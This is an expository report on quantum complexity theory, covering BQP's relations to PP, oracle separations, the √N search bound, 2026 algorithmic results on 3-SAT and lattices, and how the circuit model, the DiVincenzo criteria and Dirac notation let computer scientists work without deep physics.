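BQP lies in PSPACE because an ordinary computer can evaluate this formula using a polynomial amount of memory. It goes through the sequences in order. For each one, it works out the t entries, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total, then reuses the same memory for the next sequence. If every entry is 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 or ±1, each product is a whole number divided by 5ᵗ, so the computer can store the total exactly in a polynomial number of digits. It then squares the total and checks whether the result is more than 1/2. The whole calculation takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

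A classical computer simulating a quantum circuit can trade time for memory. For example, a circuit might have 100 qubits and use only Toffoli and Hadamard gates, which are enough to solve every problem in BQP. Storing all the amplitudes requires memory for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, and updating them takes about that many operations per gate. The path method needs only a few thousand bits of memory, but each Hadamard gate doubles the number of paths, so a circuit with 1,000 Hadamard gates has about 10³⁰¹ paths to add up.

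The same paths lead to a tighter bound, that BQP lies in PP. If a circuit has h Hadamard gates, it has 2ʰ paths, and their amplitudes all have the same size and differ only in sign. Consider an ordinary machine that picks two of these paths at random and follows both:

- If they end at different strings, it flips a coin for its answer.
- If they end at the same string and have the same sign, it gives the answer that the string stands for.
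- If they end at the same string and have opposite signs, it gives the opposite answer.

The probability of a string is the square of a sum over paths, which has a term for each pair of paths, so the machine should sample pairs. If the quantum circuit outputs yes with probability p, the machine outputs yes with probability 1/2 + (2p − 1)/2ʰ⁺¹. That is more than 1/2 exactly when p is, as PP requires. The margin is exponentially small, so the machine is useless in practice. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang were the first to prove that BQP lies in PP, and Fortnow and John Rogers later gave a proof by counting paths.

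The argument doesn't depend on the 2/3 threshold. As Watrous notes, a quantum computer that only has to be right with probability above 1/2 therefore solves exactly the problems in PP, which are the same problems a classical computer with coin flips can solve when it too needs no fixed margin above 1/2.

Fortnow and Rogers also found a smaller class that contains BQP. Dropping the requirement that T be unitary from the matrix definition of BQP gives this class, AWPP, which lies inside PP. One consequence is that giving a PP machine access to answers for any BQP problem doesn't let it solve any new problems. If quantum computers could solve every problem in NP, access to answers for NP problems wouldn't help a PP machine either, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The best upper bounds don't rule out BQP being much larger than BPP.

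### Why the details do not matter

A complexity class is a poor subject for theorems if its contents change with every choice in the definition. BQP stays the same under several such choices. For example, Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang showed that the amplitudes 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and ±1 are enough to define the class, and Robert Solovay and Andrew Yao showed this independently.

A related worry was that quantum computers might be analog machines, which get their power from infinitely precise numbers. Bernstein and Vazirani proved that a computation of T steps needs only about log T bits of precision in its amplitudes. An early version of their paper required T bits, and Richard Lipton pointed out how much the difference matters. Each extra bit halves the permitted error, so T bits would mean setting a physical quantity, such as the angle of a polarizer, to one part in 2ᵀ, while log T bits require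 only one part in a polynomial of T.

Using BQP algorithms as subroutines is harder. A BQP algorithm only has to work on definite inputs, but a larger quantum program may call it on a superposition of inputs, and any data left in its scratch qubits would disrupt the interference the larger program relies on. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani solved this by repeating the subroutine to make its error exponentially small, then applying Bennett's cleaning method. The resulting subroutine behaves almost exactly like an oracle, so a BQP machine that can call other BQP machines still can't solve any problems outside BQP (BQP^BQP = BQP).

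Researchers have also proposed quantum computers that look nothing like circuits, and three of the main proposals have the same power as circuits, up to polynomial factors.

- In the adiabatic model, a physical system starts in its lowest-energy state, and the operator slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer. In 2004 Dorit Aharonov and five colleagues showed how to convert any circuit into such a process. The final state is a superposition of all the stages of the circuit's computation, each with a clock reading attached, and a measurement finds the finished stage often enough to be useful. In the other direction, a circuit can imitate slow change by many small steps.
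- In the measurement-based model, which Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel introduced in 2001, the computer prepares a large entangled state that doesn't depend on the program. It then computes only by measuring the qubits one after another, and earlier results determine how it measures later ones. A circuit can do the same by postponing its measurements.
- In the topological model, the operator moves particles around one another in a plane, and the gate depends only on how their paths are braided. In 2002 Michael Freedman, Alexei Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang showed that circuits can simulate this efficiently, while Freedman, Michael Larsen and Wang showed that some such particles can approximate any circuit.

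Some quantum classes are less stable than BQP. If an algorithm must never err, replacing a gate with a close approximation can remove a problem from the class, so which problems are solvable may depend on the gate set. BQP avoids this dependence because it allows small errors.

### What a black box can prove

No one has been able to prove outright that BQP is larger than BPP, so theorists compared the two classes when both kinds of machine can query the same oracle, because counting queries is much easier than ruling out every clever algorithm. In 1992, David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa used the problem of deciding whether a function's outputs are all equal or half 0s and half 1s. A quantum computer solves it with certainty in one query, but a classical computer can solve it almost as reliably by random sampling, so the problem doesn't separate BQP from BPP.

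Bernstein and Vazirani found one that does. It builds on a simpler problem, in which the task is to find a string s of n bits hidden in an oracle. Given a string x, the oracle returns f(x), which is 1 if the number of positions where s and x both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. An ordinary algorithm needs n queries to find s, because each query gives only one bit of information, but a quantum circuit needs only one query. The circuit works like the one for Deutsch's problem, with Hadamard gates on every qubit before and after the query. There are 2ⁿ paths to the final string s, each with an amplitude of 1/2ⁿ before any minus signs. The query gives the path through x a minus sign whenever f(x) = 1, and the last Hadamard gates give it another in exactly the same cases, so the signs cancel. The amplitudes of these paths therefore add up to 1, and a measurement gives s with certainty.

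To widen the gap, Bernstein and Vazirani nested the problem. The solver now has to work out f(x) from the hidden string of another instance instead of looking it up, and that instance's values depend on further instances, and so on for d levels. An ordinary algorithm needs about n times as many queries for every level, or about nᵈ in all. The quantum algorithm solves each instance once and then runs the solution backwards to clear its scratch qubits, so its number of queries only doubles at each level, to about 2ᵈ. For n = 1,024 and d = 10, that is about 10³⁰ queries against about 1,000. With log n levels, the quantum algorithm runs in polynomial time, which no ordinary algorithm can do even with coin flips. Daniel Simon soon made the gap exponential, with a technique that Shor then used for factoring.

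These gaps all depend on a promise about what the oracle contains. Robert Beals and colleagues showed that after t queries, the probability that a quantum algorithm accepts is a polynomial of degree at most 2t in the oracle's bits. From this they proved that when the problem has a definite answer for every possible oracle, an ordinary algorithm needs at most polynomially more queries than a quantum one. (The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns a similar limit for algorithms that only have to work on most inputs.)

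An oracle separation between BPP and BQP shows that any proof that the classes are equal would have to use more than query access. Most standard simulation arguments, such as the path sum, work equally well with any oracle attached, so they cannot provide such a proof. The separation does not show that BQP is larger than BPP in the real world, where an algorithm can often read the program that computes f.

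### Why search needs about √N queries

Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani used oracles to find a limit on quantum computers. Suppose a black box holds N bits, and an algorithm must determine whether all are 0 or exactly one is 1. They proved that a quantum computer needs a number of queries proportional to √N.

The proof starts by running the algorithm, which makes T queries, on the box that holds only 0s. At each query, a position's weight is the total squared amplitude of the branches that query it. The weights at one query add up to at most 1, so over the whole run they add up to at most T. Since there are N positions, some position x has a total weight of at most T/N.

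We now change the oracle's value at x to 1, one query at a time, from the last query to the first. If x has weight w at a query, changing the oracle's reply there moves the state by at most 2√w. The gates that follow are unitary, so they cannot increase this distance. The final state therefore moves by at most 2(√w₁ + … + √w_T). Since the weights add up to at most T/N, this sum is largest when each weight is 1/N, so the total distance is at most 2T/√N.

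If the algorithm is right with probability 2/3 in both cases, its probability of outputting yes must differ between them by at least 1/3. Moving a state by ε changes a probability by at most 2ε, so 4T/√N must be at least 1/3, and T must be at least √N/12. For a trillion positions, T is at least 83,000 queries. Grover's search algorithm, which came after this proof, uses about 785,000, so it is within a constant factor of the best possible.

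The square root comes from the rule that probabilities are squared amplitudes. A classical randomized algorithm that makes T queries also has some position that it looks at with probability at most T/N, but changing that position can affect its answer with at most that probability. It therefore needs a number of queries proportional to N.

A quantum computer that searches the 2ⁿ possible solutions to an NP problem without using the problem's structure needs about 2ⁿ⁄² steps. This is strong evidence against the popular belief that quantum computers solve such problems by testing every solution at once. But it leaves open whether NP lies in BQP, because a better algorithm might exploit that structure. Most theorists expect that the structure isn't enough to put NP in BQP.

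### Beyond the polynomial hierarchy

An NP problem is to decide whether there is a y with some easily checked property. Problems with more quantifiers can be harder, such as deciding whether there is a y such that, for every z, some easily checked property holds. The polynomial hierarchy consists of all problems of this form with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". It contains BPP, but Fortnow listed in his paper as an open question whether it also contains BQP. The only evidence that it doesn't was Bernstein and Vazirani's nested problem, and he noted that this problem could be solved with only slightly more than a constant number of alternations.

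In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal constructed an oracle relative to which BQP is not in the polynomial hierarchy. The oracle holds two lists, f and g, each with N entries of +1 or −1. Either all the entries are independent coin flips, or g tends to agree in sign with the list produced by applying Hadamard gates to f. A quantum circuit can test which case holds by querying f, applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit and then querying g. Its advantage over guessing is about 1/log N, which repetition can amplify.

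A machine in the hierarchy that queries an oracle behaves like a circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, whose input is the whole contents of the oracle. Raz and Tal showed that no such circuit of reasonable size can distinguish the two cases with an advantage much greater than 1/√N. Each entry on its own looks like a fair coin flip, and the correlation between any entry of f and any entry of g is only about 1/√N. Tal had already shown that circuits with few layers depend only weakly on pairs of entries. That left larger groups of entries, which Raz and Tal handled by building the correlated lists in many tiny random steps, so that only pairs matter in each step.

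Fortnow and Rogers had constructed an oracle with the opposite effect, which makes BQP equal to P while the hierarchy has infinitely many levels. Proof methods that work with every oracle therefore cannot place BQP inside the hierarchy or show that quantum computers are stronger than ordinary ones.

### The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT

Grover's algorithm treats a logical formula as a black box that accepts or rejects an assignment of true and false to its n variables. An algorithm that reads the formula may do better, and in October 2026 such an algorithm changed the comparison between quantum and ordinary computers on 3-SAT. This important problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables. The exponential time hypothesis had stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0.

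OpenAI refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal AI model found. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model had independently found an algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than a fixed fraction of n. For n = 2¹⁰⁰, log log n/√log n is still about 0.66.

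Before October, the fastest known method for large 3-SAT instances was quantum. It applied a Grover-like speedup to the best ordinary backtracking search, as *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) explains. This roughly halves the exponent, but the running time still has the form cⁿ with c > 1. For large enough n, the new algorithm on an ordinary computer is faster, so the asymptotic quantum advantage on 3-SAT is gone. The same is true for clauses of any fixed length.

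"Large enough" here means far larger than any real instance. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search. It therefore doesn't change how Grover-style methods compare with ordinary ones on formulas that fit in a computer's memory.

The lower bound of about √N queries also stands, since it applies to black boxes and the new algorithm reads the formula. The new algorithm speeds up some other NP problems, such as coloring a network with three colors, because they translate into 3-SAT with few extra variables. But it does not speed up NP problems in general. The best ordinary algorithms for the traveling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues,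 2026) notes that it is still open whether an ordinary algorithm can solve SAT with clauses of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for some fixed ε > 0. Grover's algorithm, which takes about 2ⁿ⁄² steps, is therefore still asymptotically faster on that problem than any known ordinary algorithm.

Counting solutions is more directly relevant to quantum computing. An amplitude depends on the difference between the number of paths with a plus sign and the number with a minus sign, and one can encode these two counts as numbers of satisfying assignments. Approximate counts would not be enough, because a circuit with 100 Hadamard gates has about 10³⁰ paths, while the difference between the two counts is typically at most about 10¹⁵. An error of 1% in each count would be far larger than that difference. The new algorithms count exactly, so they can simulate quantum circuits.

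However, the formula needs variables for the gates as well as the qubits. Meichanetzidis and colleagues calculate that the method beats storing all the amplitudes only if the number of gates grows more slowly than n√log n, where n is now the number of qubits. That covers some very shallow circuits. Shor's algorithm needs about n² log n gates, and even Oded Regev's leaner factoring algorithm needs about n^(3/2). This approach would need a counting algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to a power of log n, for ordinary computers to come close to quantum ones on every problem in BQP. The new counting algorithms are much slower than that.

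### Factoring and lattices in late 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had published a proof of whether BQP equals P, or a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. Rumors of such an algorithm spread in November, but The Defiant found no public confirmation of one (*Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors*, 2026). Six papers from Google Research contributed to the confusion. A security executive who examined them said that they prove the running time of a known method, the number field sieve, without unproven assumptions, but do not make it faster (BigGo Finance, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*, 2026).

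On November 30 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption standards depend on these problems being hard even for quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the running time as n^O(log n) when one parameter, the rank, is fixed. This is quasi-polynomial, slightly slower than the polynomial time needed to put the problems in BQP, and the exponent also grows with the rank. Attacking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no comparable improvement for ordinary computers, so for these problems, as for factoring, the best known quantum algorithm is now asymptotically much faster than the best known classical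 one.

A fast ordinary algorithm for factoring would remove the best-known reason to think that BQP is larger than BPP. It would not prove the two classes equal, and the oracle separations would still hold.

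## Why the physics could be left out

At a conference in Santa Barbara in December 2001, Mermin told the director of the Institute for Theoretical Physics about a course on quantum computing for computer scientists. The first four or five lectures covered all the quantum mechanics the students needed. The director replied that physicists take years to develop a feeling for quantum mechanics, so an application that needs only a four-hour introduction can't have serious intellectual content.

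Mermin thought this was a good point. But computer scientists and mathematicians with no background in physics had learned the theory quickly and made important contributions to quantum computing. He gave three reasons why they could.

### Mermin's three reasons

The first reason is that the abstract machine is a very simple physical system. It has finitely many parts, each with two states, and it changes in discrete steps. Much of the mathematical difficulty of quantum mechanics comes from continuous systems, such as an electron that can be anywhere in a region of space. The circuit model even omits Planck's constant, which appears throughout physics textbooks, and a quantum optician once complained to Mermin about this.

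Planck's constant disappears when engineers turn a continuous process into a gate. Raising the energy of the state |1⟩ by E for a time t multiplies its amplitude by e^(−iEt/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. To make a Z gate, engineers choose t = πħ/E, so that the factor is −1. If E corresponds to a frequency of one megahertz, t is half a microsecond. A programmer can then use the Z gate without knowing E, t or ħ.

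Mermin's second reason is that computer scientists can skip the hardest skill in quantum mechanics, deciding how the theory applies to a real experiment. DiVincenzo's *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two quantum dots, which are tiny traps for electrons, share a single electron. If 1 means that a dot holds an electron, experimenters can prepare the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, which looks like two entangled qubits. But superpositions of states with different numbers of electrons, such as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, are impossible, so the dots can't reach most two-qubit states. Together they form one qubit, whose two states are "electron on the left" and "electron on the right". DiVincenzo reports that various proposals for quantum computers failed because of mistakes of this kind. Someone who starts from the circuit model can't make this mistake,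 because the model begins with qubits that someone else has already identified.

The third reason is that people can study what a machine could do without knowing how to build it. Fortnow makes the same argument by comparing quantum computers to cars. He drives without much idea of what a carburetor does, and he studies the complexity of ordinary computers without really understanding transistors. He also often works on nondeterministic machines, which have no physical counterpart.

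Mermin allows two exceptions. People who design algorithms for the adiabatic model need somewhat more physics, because they use the machine more like an analog device. Error correction requires the extra assumption that the rules for qubits also apply to anything the qubits might interact with. A computer scientist who finds this too sweeping can instead model the surroundings as a large number of extra qubits that interact slightly with the ones in the program.

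### What four hours can teach

A theory with a few simple rules can have deep consequences, though the director's objection assumes it can't. Mathematics has many examples. A child can learn what a prime number is in a few minutes, but mathematicians have studied primes for centuries. In quantum computing, the proof that search needs about √N queries is a substantial result, yet it uses little more than the rules for gates and measurements. The subject does take years of training, but much of that training is in computer science. Ran Raz and Avishay Tal relied on years of work on Boolean circuits when they separated BQP from the polynomial hierarchy relative to an oracle, and Mermin's students already knew a good deal of mathematics when they arrived.

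However, four hours is not enough to learn whether the rules describe anything real. Mermin concedes that considering only two-state systems loses "much wisdom", though none that mattered to the theory of quantum computation at the time. Fortnow's argument is also conditional. He says that computer scientists can do without the physics "given a good model of a quantum computer", so someone has to supply that model and have grounds for calling it good.

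### Laws that were already settled

Both authors assume that physicists already knew the laws. Physicists had agreed on the basic rules of quantum mechanics by about 1930 and had tested them in many experiments since. Deutsch could therefore derive a computer from the rules in 1985, and others could prove theorems about it, without a machine to examine. In *Copenhagen Computation*, Mermin calls quantum computation the first application of quantum mechanics that doesn't use it to further our understanding of the physical world.

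Physicists did not have to agree on what quantum mechanics means, because they calculate the same probabilities whether they think a quantum state is a property of a physical system or only a device for calculating probabilities. They still argue about which it is. Mermin teaches measurement as a black-box gate, defined only by what it does. He thinks it helps that his students don't know physics, because this keeps them from being tempted to treat the state as a property of the qubit.

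If the laws of physics had been slightly different, the theorems could have been very different. Suppose the probability of a string were the cube of its amplitude's size, or any higher whole-number power, instead of the square, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Bebel and Yuen (2011), in *BQP_p = PP for integer p > 2*, prove that quantum computers could then efficiently solve every problem in PP, which includes all of NP.

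A small nonlinear term in the equation for how quantum states evolve would be just as drastic. Unitary gates never change the angle between two states, and the √N lower bound for search depends on this. A nonlinear gate could increase that angle. If it doubled the angle with each use, 100 uses would turn an angle of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ into one that a measurement could easily detect. According to *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, a machine with arbitrary nonlinear gates and no errors could solve every problem in PSPACE.

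An outsider could safely ignore imprecise gates, because Bernstein and Vazirani had shown that small errors in the amplitudes do little harm. Uncertainty about the laws of quantum mechanics could not be ignored in the same way, because even a small change to them could change which problems a quantum computer can solve efficiently. But physicists had good reason to think the laws were exactly right. Aaronson writes in *Is Quantum Mechanics An Island In Theoryspace?* that many physicists see quantum mechanics as an island, because changing any one part of it makes the whole structure collapse. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who found it striking that nobody had come up with a logically consistent theory close to quantum mechanics.

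### What the hardware has to provide

The laws of physics allow qubits to exist, but engineers still have to make them behave like the qubits in the model. In 2000, DiVincenzo published five requirements for a physical quantum computer, which physicists now call the DiVincenzo criteria. Each corresponds to something a programmer takes for granted. The third concerns decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition.

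| What the programmer takes for granted | What the hardware must provide | A difficulty that DiVincenzo describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are as many qubits as the program needs. | A scalable system of well-characterized qubits | Many systems have more than two levels, and the controls must keep the qubit out of the others. |
| The qubits start in a definite string. | A way to set qubits to a simple state, such as all 0s | Error correction needs a continuous supply of fresh 0s, perhaps from a "qubit conveyor belt". |
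| The state changes only when a gate acts. | Decoherence times much longer than the time a gate takes | By the estimates of 2000, decoherence should take 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a gate. |
| Any gate is available. | A universal set of gates | In some systems, engineers can't switch off certain interactions between qubits. |
| Measurement gives the right result. | The ability to measure specific qubits | Detectors are imperfect, but if they are right 90% of the time, three runs and a majority vote give about 97%. |

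Two further requirements, for sending qubits from one place to another, apply only to quantum communication.

The list works like a contract. Computer scientists may assume everything in the left-hand column, and physicists know what they have to deliver without studying any algorithms. It also means that when a device doesn't match the model, engineers change the device, whereas a scientist whose model doesn't match nature has to change the model. For example, the company Quantinuum uses barium ions as qubits. The two energy levels that stand for 0 and 1 lie close to six others, and an ion that leaks into one of those is no longer a qubit. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes using light to push leaked ions back, which reduces leakage by a factor of 6.5.

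Software hides further differences between machines. Physics Today's *What's under the hood of a quantum computer?* (2025) describes a firmware layer that adjusts the control pulses to each device's quirks, and a compiler that swaps qubit states when a gate has to act on two qubits that aren't connected.

The contract also affects the rules of the model. In mathematics, a unitary matrix on 1,000 qubits is a single operation, and if programmers could use any such matrix as one step, every computation would take one step. The model instead counts gates that each act on a few qubits. Mermin explains that software designers accept this restriction because engineers can hope to build such gates. Physics therefore still affects how the model counts steps, though a programmer doesn't need to know where the rule came from.

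### Why programmers can treat gates as perfect

Real gates sometimes fail, but the threshold theorem shows that engineers can still run a circuit of any length as reliably as they like, provided every gate fails with a probability below a fixed threshold. A circuit with a billion gates therefore doesn't need a failure rate well below one in a billion. The number of qubits and gates grows only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm.

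Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, prove this by replacing each qubit with a block of qubits and each gate with a procedure that can survive a few faults. They then repeat the replacement on each new circuit. In a simple case, each round squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, so an error rate that starts at a tenth of the threshold falls to a hundred-millionth of it after three rounds.

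The proof assumes that faults in different places and at different times are nearly independent. Experiments partly support this assumption. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) found that larger blocks reduced errors, but that rare bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour, limited the improvement. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations over time. Each increase in the size of their blocks reduced errors about 12-fold, down to about five in a million per round of error correction.

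Theorists were using the circuit model before they had this guarantee. Aharonov and Ben-Or published the first version of their proof in 1997, three years after Shor's factoring algorithm. In the meantime, some scientists argued that nobody could protect quantum information from noise, because quantum states vary continuously and can't be copied. If those scientists had been right, the theorems about circuits would still have been true but would not have applied to any large-scale machine anyone could build.

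Hardware that meets these conditions is only now appearing. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first tiny computations with error correction from start to finish took place in 2024 and 2025. The plan, written for the US Department of Energy, calls for a machine with at least 100 error-corrected qubits by 2028. Hiding the errors takes a lot of computation. Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues estimate that a large machine may need an ordinary computer performing up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, partly to work out which errors have occurred.

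### Four conditions for a shareable abstraction

The quantum case suggests four conditions an abstraction should meet for outsiders to work on it. The list is this report's own summary and doesn't come from Mermin, Fortnow or DiVincenzo.

- Self-contained: an outsider can learn all the rules without first learning the field they came from. A few pages of linear algebra are enough to define the circuit model.
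- Faithful: what people prove in the model also holds for the real thing, within known limits. For quantum circuits, this depends on the settled laws, the engineers' success in meeting DiVincenzo's criteria and the threshold theorem.
- Robust: the main results survive changes in the details. BQP remains the same class when a theorist switches to another universal set of gates.
- Checkable: the people who use the model can tell whether a result is correct. One computer scientist can check another's proof about BQP without consulting a physicist or running an experiment.

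Computer scientists can check a proof in the model, but they mostly have to trust physicists that the model matches the physics, as a programmer trusts the people who designed the processor. This worked well in quantum computing because physicists agreed about the rules, for reasons that did not depend on anything computer scientists would later prove.

### Analogies, toy models and benchmarks

Other simplifications also help outsiders, but they don't meet all four conditions. An analogy points out a resemblance without giving rules for how far it extends. Someone who knows only the familiar analogy that "a quantum computer tries every answer at once" couldn't work out that search still takes about √N queries. An analogy may still lead someone to a good idea, but they need something else to check whether the idea is right.

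A toy model has exact rules, so people can prove things about it, but it leaves out so much that the results may not hold for the real system. The Hubbard model, for example, describes electrons hopping between the points of a lattice. Bennink and colleagues call it one of the simplest models that shows some of the behavior of high-temperature superconductors. Physicists learn a lot from it, but proving a theorem about the Hubbard model doesn't prove the same thing about any particular superconductor. The same equations can be a toy model for one purpose and a faithful abstraction for another. The circuit model would have been only a toy model of real machines if the threshold theorem had turned out to be false.

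A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Outsiders can often compete on it without knowing much about the field, and others can check their scores. But a score describes how a particular system did on particular tasks, and a benchmark has no rules for deriving what another system will do. In *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing*, Palsberg, Cong and colleagues (2026) value benchmarks for coordinating research, but warn that simple scores can hide important trade-offs, such as between the number of qubits and the running time.

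Funding officials found DiVincenzo's list useful for measuring the progress of their programs. DiVincenzo (2018), in *Looking back at the DiVincenzo criteria*, recalls first hearing the name "DiVincenzo criteria" in 2001, when a US intelligence funding agency had commissioned a roadmap for the field. Tahan (2024), in *The simplest quantum computer*, judges that almost every leading type of qubit could meet the core criteria by 2024, although combining large numbers of qubits was still very hard. Funders can use such a list to judge how far the hardware has come, but they still need the circuit model to work out what the finished machine could compute.

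### Two older abstractions

Boolean circuits meet the four conditions too. Their rules fit on a page, and anyone who knows them can check a proof. They are robust because a designer who replaces AND, OR and NOT with NAND needs at most three times as many gates. Their counterpart of the threshold theorem is John von Neumann's 1956 result, which Aharonov and Ben-Or mention, that a circuit can compute reliably even when its components sometimes fail. The model is less faithful about speed, because counting gates leaves out the time signals spend traveling along wires.

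Boolean circuits became faithful by a different route from quantum circuits. Engineers tried relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and designed each to behave like the gates in the model, without first deriving those gates from the laws of physics. An abstraction can therefore be faithful without a complete theory of the underlying system, if people control the system well enough to make it match the abstraction.

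The entropy Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 is a more complicated case. For a source that produces symbols independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per symbol. Four symbols with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have an entropy of 1.75 bits. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use exactly that many bits per symbol on average, and Shannon proved that no code that lets the receiver recover every message can use fewer. The definition is self-contained and the proof is easy to check. The result is also robust, since it holds whether the message travels by telegraph or by radio, and changing the base of the logarithm changes only the unit.

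How faithfully entropy describes a source depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. If the letters of English are treated as independent, their frequencies give about 4.1 bits per letter. But each letter depends heavily on the ones before it. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated from their success that the real figure is around 1 bit. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes a source that produces gibberish with the letter frequencies of English.

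Shannon also left out meaning on purpose. A reader learns nothing from a page of random letters, yet it has a higher entropy than a page of English. People who use entropy to measure how much readers learn from a text are relying on an analogy, because Shannon's theorems don't cover that use.

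## How notation and textbooks settled a common vocabulary

The word "qubit" came from an attempt to extend Shannon's theory of information to quantum systems. In 1992 two physicists, Benjamin Schumacher and William Wootters, joked that quantum information needed its own unit and that they could measure things in qubits. According to Science News' *A quarter century ago, the qubit was born* (2017), Schumacher soon decided the joke was a good idea. He proved a theorem about qubits over the summer and defined the term in a talk at a Dallas conference later that year.

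The theorem is a quantum version of Shannon's result on compressing messages. Suppose a source sends qubits that are equally likely to be in |0⟩ or in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Two equally likely ordinary symbols would need one bit each. But these two states overlap, and no measurement can distinguish this source from one that sends two perpendicular states with probabilities of about 0.854 and 0.146. Shannon's formula gives those probabilities an entropy of 0.60, so a sender can compress 1,000 of the qubits into about 600 and the receiver can recover the originals almost perfectly. In *A Brief Prehistory of Qubits*, a 2011 talk, Schumacher recalls that he turned to this problem after a different question about quantum entropy proved too hard. The ideas from this work later helped to answer that earlier question.

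Schumacher submitted his paper in 1993, but it didn't appear until April 1995. In the acknowledgments, he says the word "qubit" was "coined in jest". John Preskill recalls in *Who named the qubit?*, a 2015 post on the Caltech blog Quantum Frontiers, that physicists had previously said "two-level quantum system". He likes the new word because it is shorter and conveys that a quantum state holds a new type of information.

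### Who used the word

Preskill's post prompted Paul Ginsparg to count how often the word "qubit" appeared on arXiv, the website he founded where researchers post their papers. Quantum Frontiers' *20 years of qubits* gives his results. The first paper to use the word, posted on March 23, 1995, was by Barenco, Bennett and colleagues, who built circuits from one-qubit gates and CNOT. They credited Schumacher for the word. The next paper in the archive, by Deutsch, Jozsa and others, used it without crediting anyone.

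Ginsparg found 669,394 uses in 29,587 papers by 2015, about 23 per paper. Three-quarters of the papers (22,096) had quantum physics as their primary subject, and another 19% were in the physics of solids and other condensed matter. All the computer science categories together had about 400 papers (1.4%), including 85 in computational complexity.

These figures don't show that few computer scientists were involved, because they classify papers by subject and not by the authors' training. Computer scientists might file a new quantum algorithm under quantum physics. The first paper on Ginsparg's list is filed there, although its authors include the mathematician Peter Shor and the computer scientist Richard Cleve. The count also leaves out papers about BQP that never mention qubits, and it includes thousands of papers about devices and materials that have little to do with algorithms. It does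 show how fast the word "qubit" spread, and that it reached fields as distant as quantitative finance.

### Dirac's brackets

Computer scientists had more trouble with the notation than with the new word. In his January 1999 talk, Fortnow said that physicists' notation had generally prevailed and become one of the main barriers to entering the field. He meant Paul Dirac's bracket notation, as in |010⟩. The brackets just denote vectors, but many computer scientists assumed that such strange symbols must reflect deep principles of quantum mechanics.

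Fortnow thought the trouble was that the brackets aren't symmetric. Computer scientists write matching pairs, such as (a + b) or [0, 1], and they read an unmatched "|" or "⟩" as a relation between two things, like "greater than". He gives an example from the paper that proved the √N limit on search:

(1/√2ⁿ) Σₓ (−1)^δ(x,y) |x⟩ = |ψ₀⟩ − (2/√2ⁿ) |y⟩.

Here δ(x,y) is 1 if x and y are the same string and 0 otherwise, and |ψ₀⟩ is the state in which every string has the same amplitude. The formula means only that y's amplitude has changed sign. For two qubits and y = 10, the list of amplitudes is (½, ½, −½, ½).

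Fortnow believed that one could easily design a more natural notation for computer scientists, "but we have already lost the battle". He compared Dirac's brackets to LaTeX, the typesetting program that theoretical computer scientists have to learn if they want to write papers together, even if they prefer another. His evidence that the notation kept people away is only his own experience. But Mermin quotes another computer scientist, a speaker at the same workshop, who had just realized that bras and kets are "just vectors". (A bra is a bracket that faces the other way, and Fortnow says it rarely comes up in quantum computing.) The notation was apparently a real obstacle, but easy to understand once somebody explained it.

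The brackets also have advantages that Fortnow doesn't discuss. The formula above is the same length for any number of qubits, while a full list of amplitudes soon becomes too long to write out. Aaronson says in the comments on his *Review of Mermin's book* (2007) that he disliked the notation at first too, but came to find it indispensable. A writer can put any description inside the bracket, such as the pair |r, xʳ mod N⟩ in Shor's algorithm, and treat the result as a vector. However, people get this benefit only after learning the notation. A mathematics student replied that they had tried several times to learn quantum physics and never got past the stage where the notation is confusing.

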